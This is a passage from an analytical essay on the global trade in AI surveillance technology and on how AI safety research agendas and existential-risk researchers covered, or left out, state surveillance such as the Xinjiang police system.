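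Feldstein replied that he was interested in governments' use of surveillance at scale. He said he learned little from a few cameras in a police department, but a thousand linked to a command center in a capital city were "a much different story." That answers the point about cameras on sale online, though a yes-or-no variable cannot record the difference in scale that he thought mattered. He removed the Axis material and the malls, explained that the water sensors had never counted toward Canada's entry, and relabeled such sources "smart city (non-surveillance)" to make that clear.

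IPVM's criticism weakens the company rankings more than the count of countries. The index listed Axis as a key supplier to China, though Axis sold very little there, and omitted Megvii, one of the country's biggest face recognition companies. IPVM argued that Huawei and IBM ranked high largely because they had documented their city projects better than their rivals. IBM had already canceled its video analytics program that spring. Huawei's lead in the index therefore partly reflects better publicity, although IPVM agreed that the company deserved a prominent place. IPVM also thought the index was an impressive effort for such a small team.

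### Later counts

Feldstein's 2022 update of the index, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, added a category for software that monitors social media and raised the total to 97 countries.

| Countries with documented government use | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries assessed | 176 | 179 |
| Any type | 75 | 97 |
| Face recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Safe city platforms | 56 | 64 |
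| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | not counted | 38 |

Smart policing shows the largest increase, but it is unclear how much of any increase came from new purchases and how much from better searching. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) reports that 52 of the 97 countries were democracies of some kind and that more than 80 countries used Chinese surveillance technology.

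Economists then used the index's bibliography to study trade in AI. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) checked its 1,300 citations and confirmed that 313 described an international AI deal. They then searched company websites and news reports for deals by many more firms, using software to flag likely deals and research assistants to verify them. They ended up with 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136.

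China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Companies from outside those two countries made more than 70% of the deals. China had a larger lead in the number of countries it sold to. It sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, while the United States sold to 57.

The study also helps explain the index's odd result about democracies. Mature democracies imported more surveillance AI overall, averaging 18.2 deals per country, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But they are also richer and import more advanced technology of most kinds, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics, and adjusted for income and distance. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were about 3 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from a given exporter than expected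 from their purchases of the other technologies.

The pattern is much stronger for Chinese exports. The model for a single exporter, leaving out the adjustments, is

trade = *b*₀ + *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*S* + *b*₃(*A* × *S*)

Here *trade* is 1 if the exporter sells a given technology to a given country and 0 otherwise. *A* is 1 if the buyer is an autocracy or weak democracy, and *S* is 1 if the technology is surveillance AI. The coefficient *b*₁ measures how much more likely these buyers are than mature democracies to import the other technologies, and *b*₃ measures how much that gap changes for surveillance AI. For China, *b*₃ is 0.22, with a standard error of 0.10, so the gap shifts by 22 percentage points toward autocracies and weak democracies. For the United States, it is about −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

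Like Feldstein, Beraja and colleagues rely on sellers' announcements. American companies might not announce sales to dictators, which would exaggerate the contrast with China, but the comparison between China and other exporters held up when the researchers excluded the United States. IPVM's complaint about mislabeled technology may also apply. One of the study's sample deals, a sale of Bosch security equipment for a bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, does not mention AI in its title. The researchers also counted sales to private companies, reasoning that many were subcontracts for governments. The deal records also don't show what buyers did with the equipment.

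### After the sale

Evidence on that is much patchier, especially in Africa. Feldstein's 2019 paper recounts a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents by intercepting encrypted messages and social media and using phone data to track people's movements. This is some of the most serious abuse in the export record, but nothing in Feldstein's account involves AI. Uganda is a clear case of AI surveillance because it later agreed to buy a face recognition system from Huawei for $126 million.

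Feldstein quotes Huawei's account of its work in Nairobi, Kenya, where the company installed 1,800 high-definition cameras and linked 195 police stations to a command center. Huawei wrote that police efficiency and detention rates "rose significantly." The company has a commercial interest in claiming this, and a higher detention rate isn't necessarily good.

Independent results were less impressive. The government in Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed flat or rose over the next several years. People Feldstein consulted in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater." Cameras that fail to reduce theft may still help police find protesters, so these results don't settle whether the systems work as tools of repression. In his 2022 report, Feldstein quoted the political scientist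 Sheena Greitens, who called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms outside China "thin to nonexistent."

A 2025 leak of internal files from Geedge Networks gave a rare inside view of a surveillance exporter. The company makes a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system China uses to censor and monitor the internet. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the files show exports to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The files also describe research on using large language models to profile people deemed "harmful" from their locations, browsing and social ties, and to predict what they would do next.

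Benson and Goldstein consider the real capabilities of these systems unclear, and they do not report that any foreign customer received the language-model tools. In notes from 2024, Geedge's researchers complained of a shortage of the chips that such models need, and then shifted toward older ways of organizing data. Geedge's known exports were internet monitoring systems, while its engineers were still trying to build the AI profiling.

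The broadest recent survey is the *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, which the London-based charity Privacy International published in October 2026. It covers face recognition, spyware, phone data extraction, social media monitoring and mass interception of communications. *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, a summary published by EDRi, describes face recognition case studies from Britain, Brazil, and Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. It also describes police using face recognition to track protesters, and governments banning face coverings at protests so that the cameras can work.

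Privacy International collected cases and did not try to count countries, so its report can't show how common the practice is or whether it is growing. The report does add examples of what governments did with the technology and to whom, which the indexes left out. Much of the report, like Citizen Lab's work eight years earlier, concerns tools that don't need AI. Spyware and phone extraction copy what is on a device, and interception collects messages in transit, though a government may use AI afterward to sort the results.

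### Pushed by sellers or pulled by buyers

Some governments and researchers describe the trade as a Chinese effort to spread authoritarian rule. There is evidence of a sales push. Feldstein found that Chinese pitches often came with soft loans, and thought the loans mattered most in countries such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda, which might not otherwise have obtained the technology. Mauritius received long-term Chinese financing on the condition that it hire Chinese contractors, and then chose Huawei to build its safe city.

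However, buyers often sought out the technology themselves. An official at Thailand's interior ministry told Feldstein that China had not offered any AI and that "Thais have to ask." Saudi Arabia bought safe city technology from Huawei, face recognition cameras from NEC and mass surveillance systems from the British company BAE. A government that buys from companies in several countries is unlikely to be carrying out a Chinese plan. Rivalry can also create demand, since a country whose neighbor has bought cheap Chinese equipment may want the same.

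Beraja and colleagues compared the timing of political unrest and surveillance AI deals. In autocracies and weak democracies, a large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a surveillance AI deal with China in the same year. They found no such rise before the unrest, in mature democracies, or in imports of American AI. The estimates are only about twice their standard errors, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The measure of unrest is also loose, because it comes from an automated database of news reports that includes demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

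Two of their other findings suggest that demand from buyers drove the sales. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. When unrest rose, imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to imports of AI, but Chinese spending on infrastructure did not, though it might have if China were simply paying more attention to governments in trouble. Still, they could not test whether China subsidized the sales, and sellers may also have targeted governments facing unrest because they were more likely to buy.

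On this evidence, demand explains more of the trade than a Chinese plan does, though cheap credit probably decided some sales to poorer countries. Demand and Chinese planning can be hard to separate in a single case. Ugandan security officials were already spying on the opposition with Huawei's help when Huawei employees encouraged them to visit Algiers and study the face recognition system the company had installed there. Uganda later agreed to buy its own.

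## What alignment research agendas said about surveillance

While investigators were tracing these systems, alignment researchers were publishing research agendas that listed the problems they thought their field should work on. These agendas are useful for measuring the gap because researchers had to choose what to include and often explained what they left out. Four technical agendas from 2015 to 2021 each cite all the earlier ones. By 2025 governments had also commissioned a survey of AI risks, and its two editions show what a larger group of experts chose to cover.

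### Before the Xinjiang findings

In the first of the four agendas, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) explicitly raised surveillance, asking how AI's ability to "interpret the data obtained from surveillance cameras, phone lines, emails" should interact with the right to privacy. The article first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and gave examples of the research that the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference called for.

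The question about surveillance and privacy was fourth in a list of five under law and ethics, between autonomous weapons and the professional duties of computer scientists. Russell and colleagues did not say who would be conducting the surveillance. The harm they mentioned was that society might miss some of the benefits of combining AI with large datasets if it handled privacy badly. They raised oppression in the item on autonomous weapons, where they asked whether these might become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists."

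The agenda lists all of this under short-term priorities. Its long-term part, about systems that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks, has no section on law or ethics. It returns to four engineering topics from the short-term part: verification (whether a system meets its formal specification), validity (whether a system that meets its specification still does things nobody wants), security (whether outsiders can manipulate the system) and control (whether people can correct the system once it is running).

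Police face recognition software could satisfy all four of the agenda's criteria and still help to fill a detention camp. It could meet its specification, identify the people the police wanted to find, resist hackers and shut down on command. The agenda therefore treated surveillance as a near-term question for lawyers and ethicists, separate from the engineering problems that later agendas took up.

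In the introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy," but the paper focuses on the technical problem of accidents.

None of the five research problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concerns surveillance. Privacy appears near the end, in a list of related topics, where it means protecting sensitive data such as medical records when engineers apply machine learning to them. The same list includes "abuse," the use of machine learning to attack or harm people. Surveillance by a police state would fit naturally there, but the only work cited under it is an open letter on autonomous weapons. A footnote gives the example of a criminal who trains a program to break into websites. It also mentions face recognition, but as a legitimate system that a criminal tries to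 fool. That example presumes that the owner of the cameras is in the right, so a Uyghur who hid from the cameras in Urumqi would count as the attacker.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave reasons for expecting more accidents that drew attention away from surveillance. It focused its concern on systems that act on the world directly, and described systems that only make recommendations to people as typically having "relatively limited potential to cause harm." Much of what the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police data system in Xinjiang, did was make recommendations. It flagged people, and officials then decided whom to detain.

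"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came closer to addressing the people under surveillance when it described side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, as a stand-in for harm to third parties. It said that a system would ideally understand everyone else around it and avoid damaging their interests. Taken literally, that would protect a person whose name is in a police database. But one method it suggested has the machine work with a human to achieve that human's goals, which would serve the police if they were the ones using it. The paper proposed an experiment in which a program would move a block without hitting any vases.

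"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016, two months before the Xinjiang police began posting the purchasing notices that Human Rights Watch later used, and 20 months before Human Rights Watch published its first account of the IJOP. The paper therefore could not have drawn on those findings, but information about state surveillance in general was available. Edward Snowden had revealed the US National Security Agency's mass collection of phone and internet data in 2013, and the paper cited the agenda in which Russell and colleagues had raised the subject.

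### After the findings

Human Rights Watch's analysis of the police app and the first edition of the AIGS Index were both available by June 2020. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, published that month, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction. They acknowledged neglecting many other safety and social issues, and wrote that this was "in no way intended as an appraisal of their importance."

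"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines an AI system as "prepotent" if it would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and if people could not stop or reverse the change even if all of them wanted to. It counts a prepotent system as misaligned only if humanity could not survive it. These definitions leave out even a permanent police state if humanity could survive under it.

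Suppose a dictator uses AI surveillance to crush all opposition, everywhere and permanently. If every human wanted to end this, that would include the dictator, who could order the system switched off, so the system isn't prepotent. Now suppose the machines keep running the police state after the dictator dies, and nobody can stop them. That system could be prepotent, but people survive, so by this definition it isn't misaligned.

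Bostrom's original definition of existential risk would cover both cases, since humanity would permanently lose its potential. Critch and Krueger discussed this kind of future but deliberately excluded it, partly to avoid arguing over which futures count as badly flawed. Their agenda therefore covered fewer outcomes than the field aimed to prevent.

Critch and Krueger also listed four general dangers that could arise if researchers succeeded in making an AI system serve one person or institution well. Developers might race to release such systems, people might grow weaker by relying on them, safety methods might fail on more powerful systems, and many systems released at once might destabilize society. The last is broad enough to include oppression, but none of the four describes a system faithfully carrying out an operator's cruel order. Critch and Krueger did mention the Holocaust when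 arguing that a persuasive AI could be dangerous, as evidence of how much harm one person's speeches can lead to.

Still, their agenda left room for work on surveillance. They wrote that present-day problems of fairness, accountability and transparency could become matters of human survival as AI grows more powerful, much as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public. They also wanted AI to be ready for oversight by people and institutions with different ideologies and politics. A researcher who took either idea seriously in 2020 would have found Xinjiang an obvious case to study.

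The 2021 agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), is a better test of whether researchers responded to the findings, because it was meant to update the earlier work with five years of hindsight since the 2016 paper. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had helped write that paper. The 2021 agenda also had a broader scope, adding the hidden capabilities of large new models and the wider setting in which people use AI.

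Hendrycks and colleagues proposed four areas of work. Robustness means keeping systems reliable in unusual situations and under attack, monitoring means watching AI systems (not people) for signs of trouble, and alignment concerns systems' goals. "Systemic safety" means using machine learning to deal with outside dangers such as cyberattacks and bad decisions by institutions.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes four research problems, and state surveillance is not one of them. The word "surveillance" appears only in the title of a book it cites, Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, to support a remark that some companies invade their users' privacy. The paper discusses face recognition as a system that needs protection from attackers. In its example, an attacker plants a hidden flaw in the face recognition software that controls access to a building, then gets in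 by wearing a particular piece of jewelry. The paper lists social manipulation, research on new weapons, and cyberattacks as things malicious people might eventually do with machine learning.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognized that whoever sets a system's goals may not have the public's interests at heart. Their examples were companies that had destroyed rainforests or lied to customers about cigarettes. They discussed governments mainly as institutions that might blunder in a crisis, as some nearly did several times in the Cold War. To reduce that risk, they suggested giving political leaders and command centers better forecasts and advice. This could help a government that misreads its enemies, but it would not address harm that a government knowingly does to its own citizens.

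The later paper's statement of scope closely resembles the one from 2016. It names AI policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, citing Dafoe's governance agenda for policy, and includes the sentence "We strongly support research on these related areas." The paper then limits its review of earlier agendas, "for purposes of scope," to work on building safe systems, and the rest of the paper mostly keeps to the same division. Both papers' statements of scope mention privacy but not state surveillance.

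An appendix to the paper rates 12 problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability, criteria close to the three that effective altruists use. Research that reduces the risk of a catastrophe gets the lowest mark for importance, and research that reduces the risk of a permanent catastrophe gets the higher marks. Work against a police state would earn a mark for importance only if that state counted as a catastrophe or might lead to one.

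The later papers also left surveillance out of their summaries of the first agenda, which had included it. Amodei and colleagues described that agenda as covering accidents briefly, along with "several other topics." Hendrycks and colleagues listed robustness, machine ethics and economic impact, "and more."

### The international reports

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) summarizes research on advanced AI instead of proposing problems to solve. World leaders requested it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and Bengio led the 96 experts who worked on it. It has a section on risks to privacy, about five pages long, and a section on technical methods for protecting privacy. Its headings on malicious uses cover fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks, but there is no heading for surveillance.

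*International AI Safety Report 2026* had a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, concentrating on "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities." In a footnote, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed privacy, bias, copyright and environmental impacts among the issues that the 2025 edition had addressed and the new one left out. They expected other assessments, such as one by a United Nations scientific panel, to cover these. Surveillance again has no heading. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that the new edition reviewed the concentration of power, but no section has that title either.

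The report's definition of its subject is stronger evidence of what it covers than its headings are, since in a report this long a section on privacy or human autonomy may well discuss the police. Both editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That definition excludes most of the AI surveillance that investigators had documented by 2020, including programs that only compare faces and the IJOP's rules about fuel and phones.

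It excludes less of the later work, which includes the language models that Chinese researchers are developing for Uyghur and Tibetan. So surveillance was becoming more relevant to general-purpose AI around the time the 2026 edition dropped privacy as a separate topic.

Governments were also more involved in these reports than in the agendas. The advisory panels for both editions included representatives of China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which could make state surveillance an awkward subject. However, the writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio and colleagues said they narrowed the 2026 edition because careful analysis is especially valuable where the risks are most uncertain.

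Bengio and colleagues counted 12 AI companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, describing how they would manage risks as they built more capable models. Each framework applies to the company's own models. It could cover a police force's use of the company's chatbot to sort intercepted messages, but not the force's use of face recognition software bought from someone else.

Only the last four documents in the table came late enough to respond to the findings from Xinjiang.

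| Document | Year | Treatment of surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 2015 | Named, as a short-term question for law and ethics |
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Not one of the five problems; privacy and abuse listed as related topics |
| Critch and Krueger | 2020 | Outside the stated scope, which is human extinction |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2021 | Absent from the text; privacy named as a related field |
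| Bengio | 2025 | No heading of its own; a section on privacy |
| Bengio and colleagues | 2026 | No heading of its own; privacy no longer a separate topic |

### What counting can show

Of the six documents, only the oldest clearly raises surveillance as a research question. The sample is small, and the documents are not independent. The 2016 and 2021 papers share two authors, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the oldest agenda, was a senior adviser on both international reports.

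Counting papers across the whole field would give a larger sample. Juric, Sandic and Brcic found a shortage of policy research in their 2020 count, which fits the pattern in the agendas, but policy includes everything from liability for car crashes to arms control. The shortage shows that few safety researchers were studying what governments should do about AI, but not how many had thought about how governments were using it.

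A keyword count would be more specific, but it could mislead. A search for "face recognition" would find the 2016 and 2021 papers, which both discuss attacks on face recognition systems. "Monitoring" would find research on watching AI models. "Privacy" would find the 2016 paper's remark about medical data and the 2026 report's footnote about what it no longer covers. Someone would have to read each result to decide whether it was about state surveillance.

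The share of AI safety papers that are about surveillance also depends on who belongs to the field. Suppose alignment groups publish 1,000 papers, of which 10 are about state surveillance, and researchers in AI ethics and human rights publish another 500, of which 100 are. If AI safety includes only the alignment groups, the share is 1 percent. If it means all work to reduce harm from AI, the simplest definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini examined, the share is 110 out of 1,500, or about 7 percent. A critic and a defender of the field could therefore cite different but correct figures for the same research.

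Even a careful count of the topics in a well-defined field's research agendas would not show what its members worried about. In 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length, though they were familiar with at least five earlier agendas, including Amodei and colleagues' and one on aligning superintelligence with human interests. Anyone who judged the field by how much space its agendas gave to existential risk would have wrongly concluded that researchers had little interest in it.

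Critch and Krueger suggested that technical work left out existential risk partly because computer scientists rarely wrote about the harm their work might do, and partly because present-day examples were convenient. Researchers could use a cleaning robot to explain a safety problem without mentioning human extinction. They had still written a great deal about existential risk, much of it in informal or nontechnical work. If they or their colleagues had also written about surveillance, that writing could likewise be missing from the technical agendas and appear in research on governance.

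## The view that existential-risk researchers did study surveillance

Some work on totalitarianism and AI surveillance appeared outside the technical agendas. Bostrom co-edited a book on global catastrophes that included a chapter on totalitarianism, and in 2018 several governance researchers explicitly discussed AI surveillance. A defender of the field can therefore argue that its critics have read only the engineers' work and overlooked that of colleagues who studied governments.

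### Why totalitarian states have not lasted

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) collected essays by 25 experts on dangers such as nuclear war, biological weapons and advanced AI, and gave totalitarianism its own chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008). Bryan Caplan, an economist, defined totalitarian governments by their aim of turning ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. Few people want to change that much, so the government has to threaten them and carry out its threats on a massive scale. Caplan described mass murder and "special prisons to isolate dangerous elements" as the methods for dealing with people who resist or can't change.

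Caplan then asked why the main totalitarian governments had been so short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. In extracts from the chapter on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that the deep question was whether this short duration was inherent in totalitarianism or an accident. If it was inherent, totalitarianism probably wasn't a global catastrophic risk, but if it was an accident, future dictators could learn from history and hold on to power indefinitely.

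Caplan's explanation was that when a dictator dies, the next leaders relax the system because they have seen that people in freer countries live better. A state could raise more loyal successors by isolating them from the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals. Caplan therefore feared any technology that helped a regime solve this succession problem, and he feared moves toward world government because a world government would have no rivals to fall behind.

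Surveillance could help a regime choose and control those heirs. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, suggests that better lie detection could keep anyone who isn't a "true believer" out of office. It also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in 2020 that AI could allow automated monitoring of everything that happens in public places. But Ord added that encrypted messages and the internet help rebels.

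The historical evidence for Caplan's argument is thin, because he bases a forecast about the next thousand years on only a handful of regimes. In a May 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said there was an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be ruling the Soviet Union if Stalin's life-extension program had worked. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, mentioned research by Anders Sandberg, who had found that longer lives would prolong such regimes only moderately, since leaders often lose power before they die. Caplan replied that this hardly ever happened to fully totalitarian rulers. The one exception he could think of was Pol Pot, whom Vietnam drove out of Cambodia.

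### Dafoe's case for studying surveillance

Dafoe considered the same danger in relation to AI. His 2018 agenda lists four sources of catastrophe, starting with "robust totalitarianism." The others are great-power war, AI systems not fully aligned with human values, and competition that pushes everyone to give up what they value. He did not present this order as a ranking, and he told readers not to expect strong advice about priorities.

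The agenda starts with the factors that help keep a government liberal and democratic, including how widely wealth is shared and which technologies of surveillance, repression, persuasion and collective action exist. People already leave a trail of search queries, emails, phone locations and images of their faces without trying to. Dafoe thought it plausible that this trail would soon reveal a person's behavior, intentions and social network. This would first shift power toward whoever could use the information, which would probably strengthen governments, especially authoritarian ones.

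Dictators have needed officers and soldiers willing to act against the public, and autonomous weapons could remove that check. With both AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, a state could find out who was organizing against it and crush them without needing anyone's consent.

Dafoe also considered how AI might help citizens. A voter could promise to support a third-party candidate if 40 percent of the electorate did the same, and software could coordinate the promises. Personal AI advisers could make it easier for people to take part in politics, but he expected advisers that good to come late, perhaps close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. By contrast, he said in an interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), that existing AI would be enough for "a full system to monitor the public," given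 more data, sensors and computing power. He didn't think such a system would be very hard to build.

Dafoe weakened the case for working on any of this when he wrote in the agenda that questions about domestic politics, including surveillance, were generally "less relevant to short timelines (e.g. AGI comes within 10 years)." He did not explain why, but the likely reason is that trends in government take decades, so if AGI arrived in 2025, the governments in charge of it would be much like those of 2018.

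There are two problems with using the remark as a reason to skip surveillance. First, Dafoe also wanted to study domestic politics because it shapes the character of the governments that will matter most, such as those of China and the United States. That seems at least as important on a short timeline, since a government that already watches everyone would have a head start in using AGI for repression. Second, Dafoe cited a survey in which the median AI expert saw about a 10 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within a decade, and thought more careful methods gave similar results. On those figures, the questions about surveillance had about a 90 percent chance of staying relevant.

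### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) came out six months before Dafoe's agenda and examined how people might use AI to do harm within about five years. It grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a sister center in Cambridge, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere. They included Dafoe, as well as Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" two years earlier. At least two of the engineers were therefore co-authors of a report that warned about surveillance.

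The report gives political security about as many pages as hacking or physical attacks. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to automate surveillance work, such as analyzing data a state has collected in bulk, and to enable new abuses as software got better at inferring people's moods and beliefs. They were most worried about authoritarian states. They also defined harm "from the victim's point of view," so police use of AI can count as harmful even when it is legal and the software works perfectly.

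But in the same passage, Brundage and colleagues drew the usual distinction between accidents and misuse, and placed AI safety research on the accident side. Amodei and Steinhardt thus helped study surveillance, but the report they signed classed it as outside their usual field. Steinhardt later co-wrote the 2021 technical agenda, which left surveillance out.

Funders worried about existential risk also supported surveillance research through a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its publications include Dahlia Peterson's *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* (2020) and a 2022 study of how much computer-vision research concerns watching people. This work is some of the best evidence that the gap was smaller than critics claim, because it dealt with surveillance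 that already existed. However, the center studies technology and national security, so a critic who defines the field narrowly could fairly say that existential-risk researchers did not do this work, even though existential-risk money paid for it.

### Surveillance as protection

Others in the field saw surveillance as something humanity might need. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or useful, but a black ball is a technology that would by default devastate the civilization that invented it. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

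If the black ball were a weapon that anyone could make at home, ordinary policing would not be enough. If one person in a million would use it, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 attackers, and a police force that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore examined what near-perfect prevention would require, including a scenario in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software alerts an officer when it detects something suspicious. He did not recommend this in general, and other defenses might be enough against some threats, such as good vaccines or protective equipment against an engineered disease.

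Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment did not cover the obedient police system, began from a similar fear. In *Surveil things, not people* (2018), he warned that one person's share of humanity's resources might someday be enough to destroy the world. He proposed tracking dangerous equipment rather than people. For example, a laboratory machine that can make viral DNA might log every use, while its owner's phone calls stayed private.

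Christiano's approach would rule out most of what the IJOP did, since borrowing a car or switching off a phone endangers no one. But monitoring things soon produces records about people. In the Xinjiang police researcher's example, a farmer suddenly buys 15 kilos of fertilizer. The surveillance is of a material that bombers use, but it leads to an officer visiting the farmer's home.

### Finding a robber without collecting everyone's records

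Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Dafoe's at Oxford, told an effective altruism conference in San Francisco that surveillance could make governments more authoritarian or fail to stop someone with a new and terrible weapon (Garfinkel 2018). People usually assume a trade-off between these risks, and Garfinkel wanted to use technology to make it less severe. He gave the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. An officer who opens a bag sees everything in it, but an accurate dog reveals only whether there is a bomb.

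His best example of a digital sniffer dog involves an unidentified robber who holds up three banks. The police can check whether anyone made calls near all three. Traditionally, they would collect every record from the cell towers near the banks and look for a name that appears in all three sets. If each tower had handled calls from 10,000 phones, they would collect 30,000 entries to find one suspect.

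Garfinkel cited a 2014 paper that shows how to find the overlap without collecting the lists. The general technique, secure multiparty computation, lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other. In a simple version, a different phone company runs each tower.

Each company picks a secret number as its key. Call the keys *a*, *b* and *c*. To lock a phone number *x*, a company raises it to the power of its key, divides by a large prime *p* and keeps only the remainder. The companies pass the lists around, shuffling them each time, until all three have locked every entry. Each phone number has then become

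*x*ᵃᵇᶜ mod *p*

whatever order the companies went in. With *p* = 23 and keys of 3, 5 and 7, for instance, the number 2 always becomes 18. The police compare the locked lists, find the code that appears on all three, and ask the companies to unlock that one. With a prime hundreds of digits long, they have no practical way to unlock the rest themselves. They end up with one or two phone numbers instead of tens of thousands.

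Garfinkel gave other examples. He believed that Estonia's government had used a similar method to look for tax fraud without seeing companies' private accounts. Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, could let an agency show that it was following rules the public had approved without revealing the rules in detail. He also thought that automation could prevent some abuses, because software lacks the personal motives that had led some analysts at the US National Security Agency to spy on former partners.

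The bank search protects the privacy of everyone except the people it finds. That is fine when police are investigating a robbery, but police in Xinjiang could use the same search to identify everyone who had made calls near all three of a group of mosques, while protecting the privacy of those who had not. A proof that the police are following approved rules is also of little use where the public has no say in the rules. Garfinkel's tools could limit surveillance in a country whose courts decide what the police may search for, but they would do much less to limit a government that wants a list of worshippers.

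This protective strand also conflicts with Caplan's chapter. Caplan worried that fear of a catastrophe would lead governments to unite and watch their populations, which is roughly the response that Bostrom examined. The disagreement is largely about which is more likely, a cheap weapon that could devastate the world or the abuse of the system built to stop it. 80,000 Hours was unsure which danger was greater. Dafoe also listed benefits of "super-surveillance", such as checking that countries keep to agreements on AI. Researchers who took both dangers seriously had a harder time deciding what they wanted than Human Rights Watch, which could condemn the IJOP without reservation.

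### Listed but hardly researched

The people this defense relies on did not think their field had studied the subject much. Garfinkel opened his talk by saying that effective altruists "don't tend to think that much about" surveillance. A few weeks earlier, Wiblin had told Caplan that work on stable totalitarianism was "more or less totally absent" from the movement.

Garfinkel's examples show how little of the evidence had reached the discussion. For China, he mentioned cameras that automatically fine jaywalkers and plans for a social credit score that could affect people's jobs and travel. He said that "none of this stuff is yet very significant." Human Rights Watch had published its first account of the IJOP more than three months earlier, though a single report is easy to miss, and the detailed analysis of the police app came out a year after he spoke. Garfinkel later described China's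 surveillance of Uyghurs as horrifying.

The interview with Caplan has a similar omission. When Wiblin asked whether social credit might stabilize China's government forever, Caplan said he was much less worried because China was authoritarian and no longer totalitarian. That may have been true of Shanghai, but in 2018 the government was sending people in Xinjiang to "political education" camps to change what they believed. Caplan's own chapter had described special prisons as a standard tool of governments that try to remake human nature, so by his definition Xinjiang was the obvious place to look for totalitarianism.

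Effective altruists' reference pages also give the problem high priority but point to little research on it. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, has a wiki entry on totalitarianism that reports 80,000 Hours' rating of the problem as a "potential highest priority area" and states that no detailed analysis exists of how AI might affect the risk of robust totalitarianism. *Surveillance*, a separate entry last edited in 2022, gives surveillance the same rating. Three of its five recommended readings are those by Bostrom, Christiano and Garfinkel, and the other two concern ways to conduct surveillance or detect crime while protecting privacy. None of the five investigates how a government had used surveillance against its people.

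Ten forum posts tagged with the topic, dated from 2018 to 2024, appear below the reading list. One makes a case for Bitcoin and another is a video about nuclear disarmament. No title mentions Xinjiang or the Uyghurs, and the post of Garfinkel's talk has no comments. Users add tags by hand, so the list probably misses some relevant posts, but a topic that might be among the world's most important would normally attract more attention than this.

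These pages also rely heavily on one another. The wiki takes its ratings from 80,000 Hours, whose older profile summarizes Caplan's chapter and quotes Dafoe's sentences on robust totalitarianism. Dafoe's sections on surveillance and on repression and persuasion are one paragraph each, and neither names a country. The mentions add up to a small literature, but their citations keep leading back to Caplan's 16-page chapter and a few paragraphs of Dafoe's agenda.

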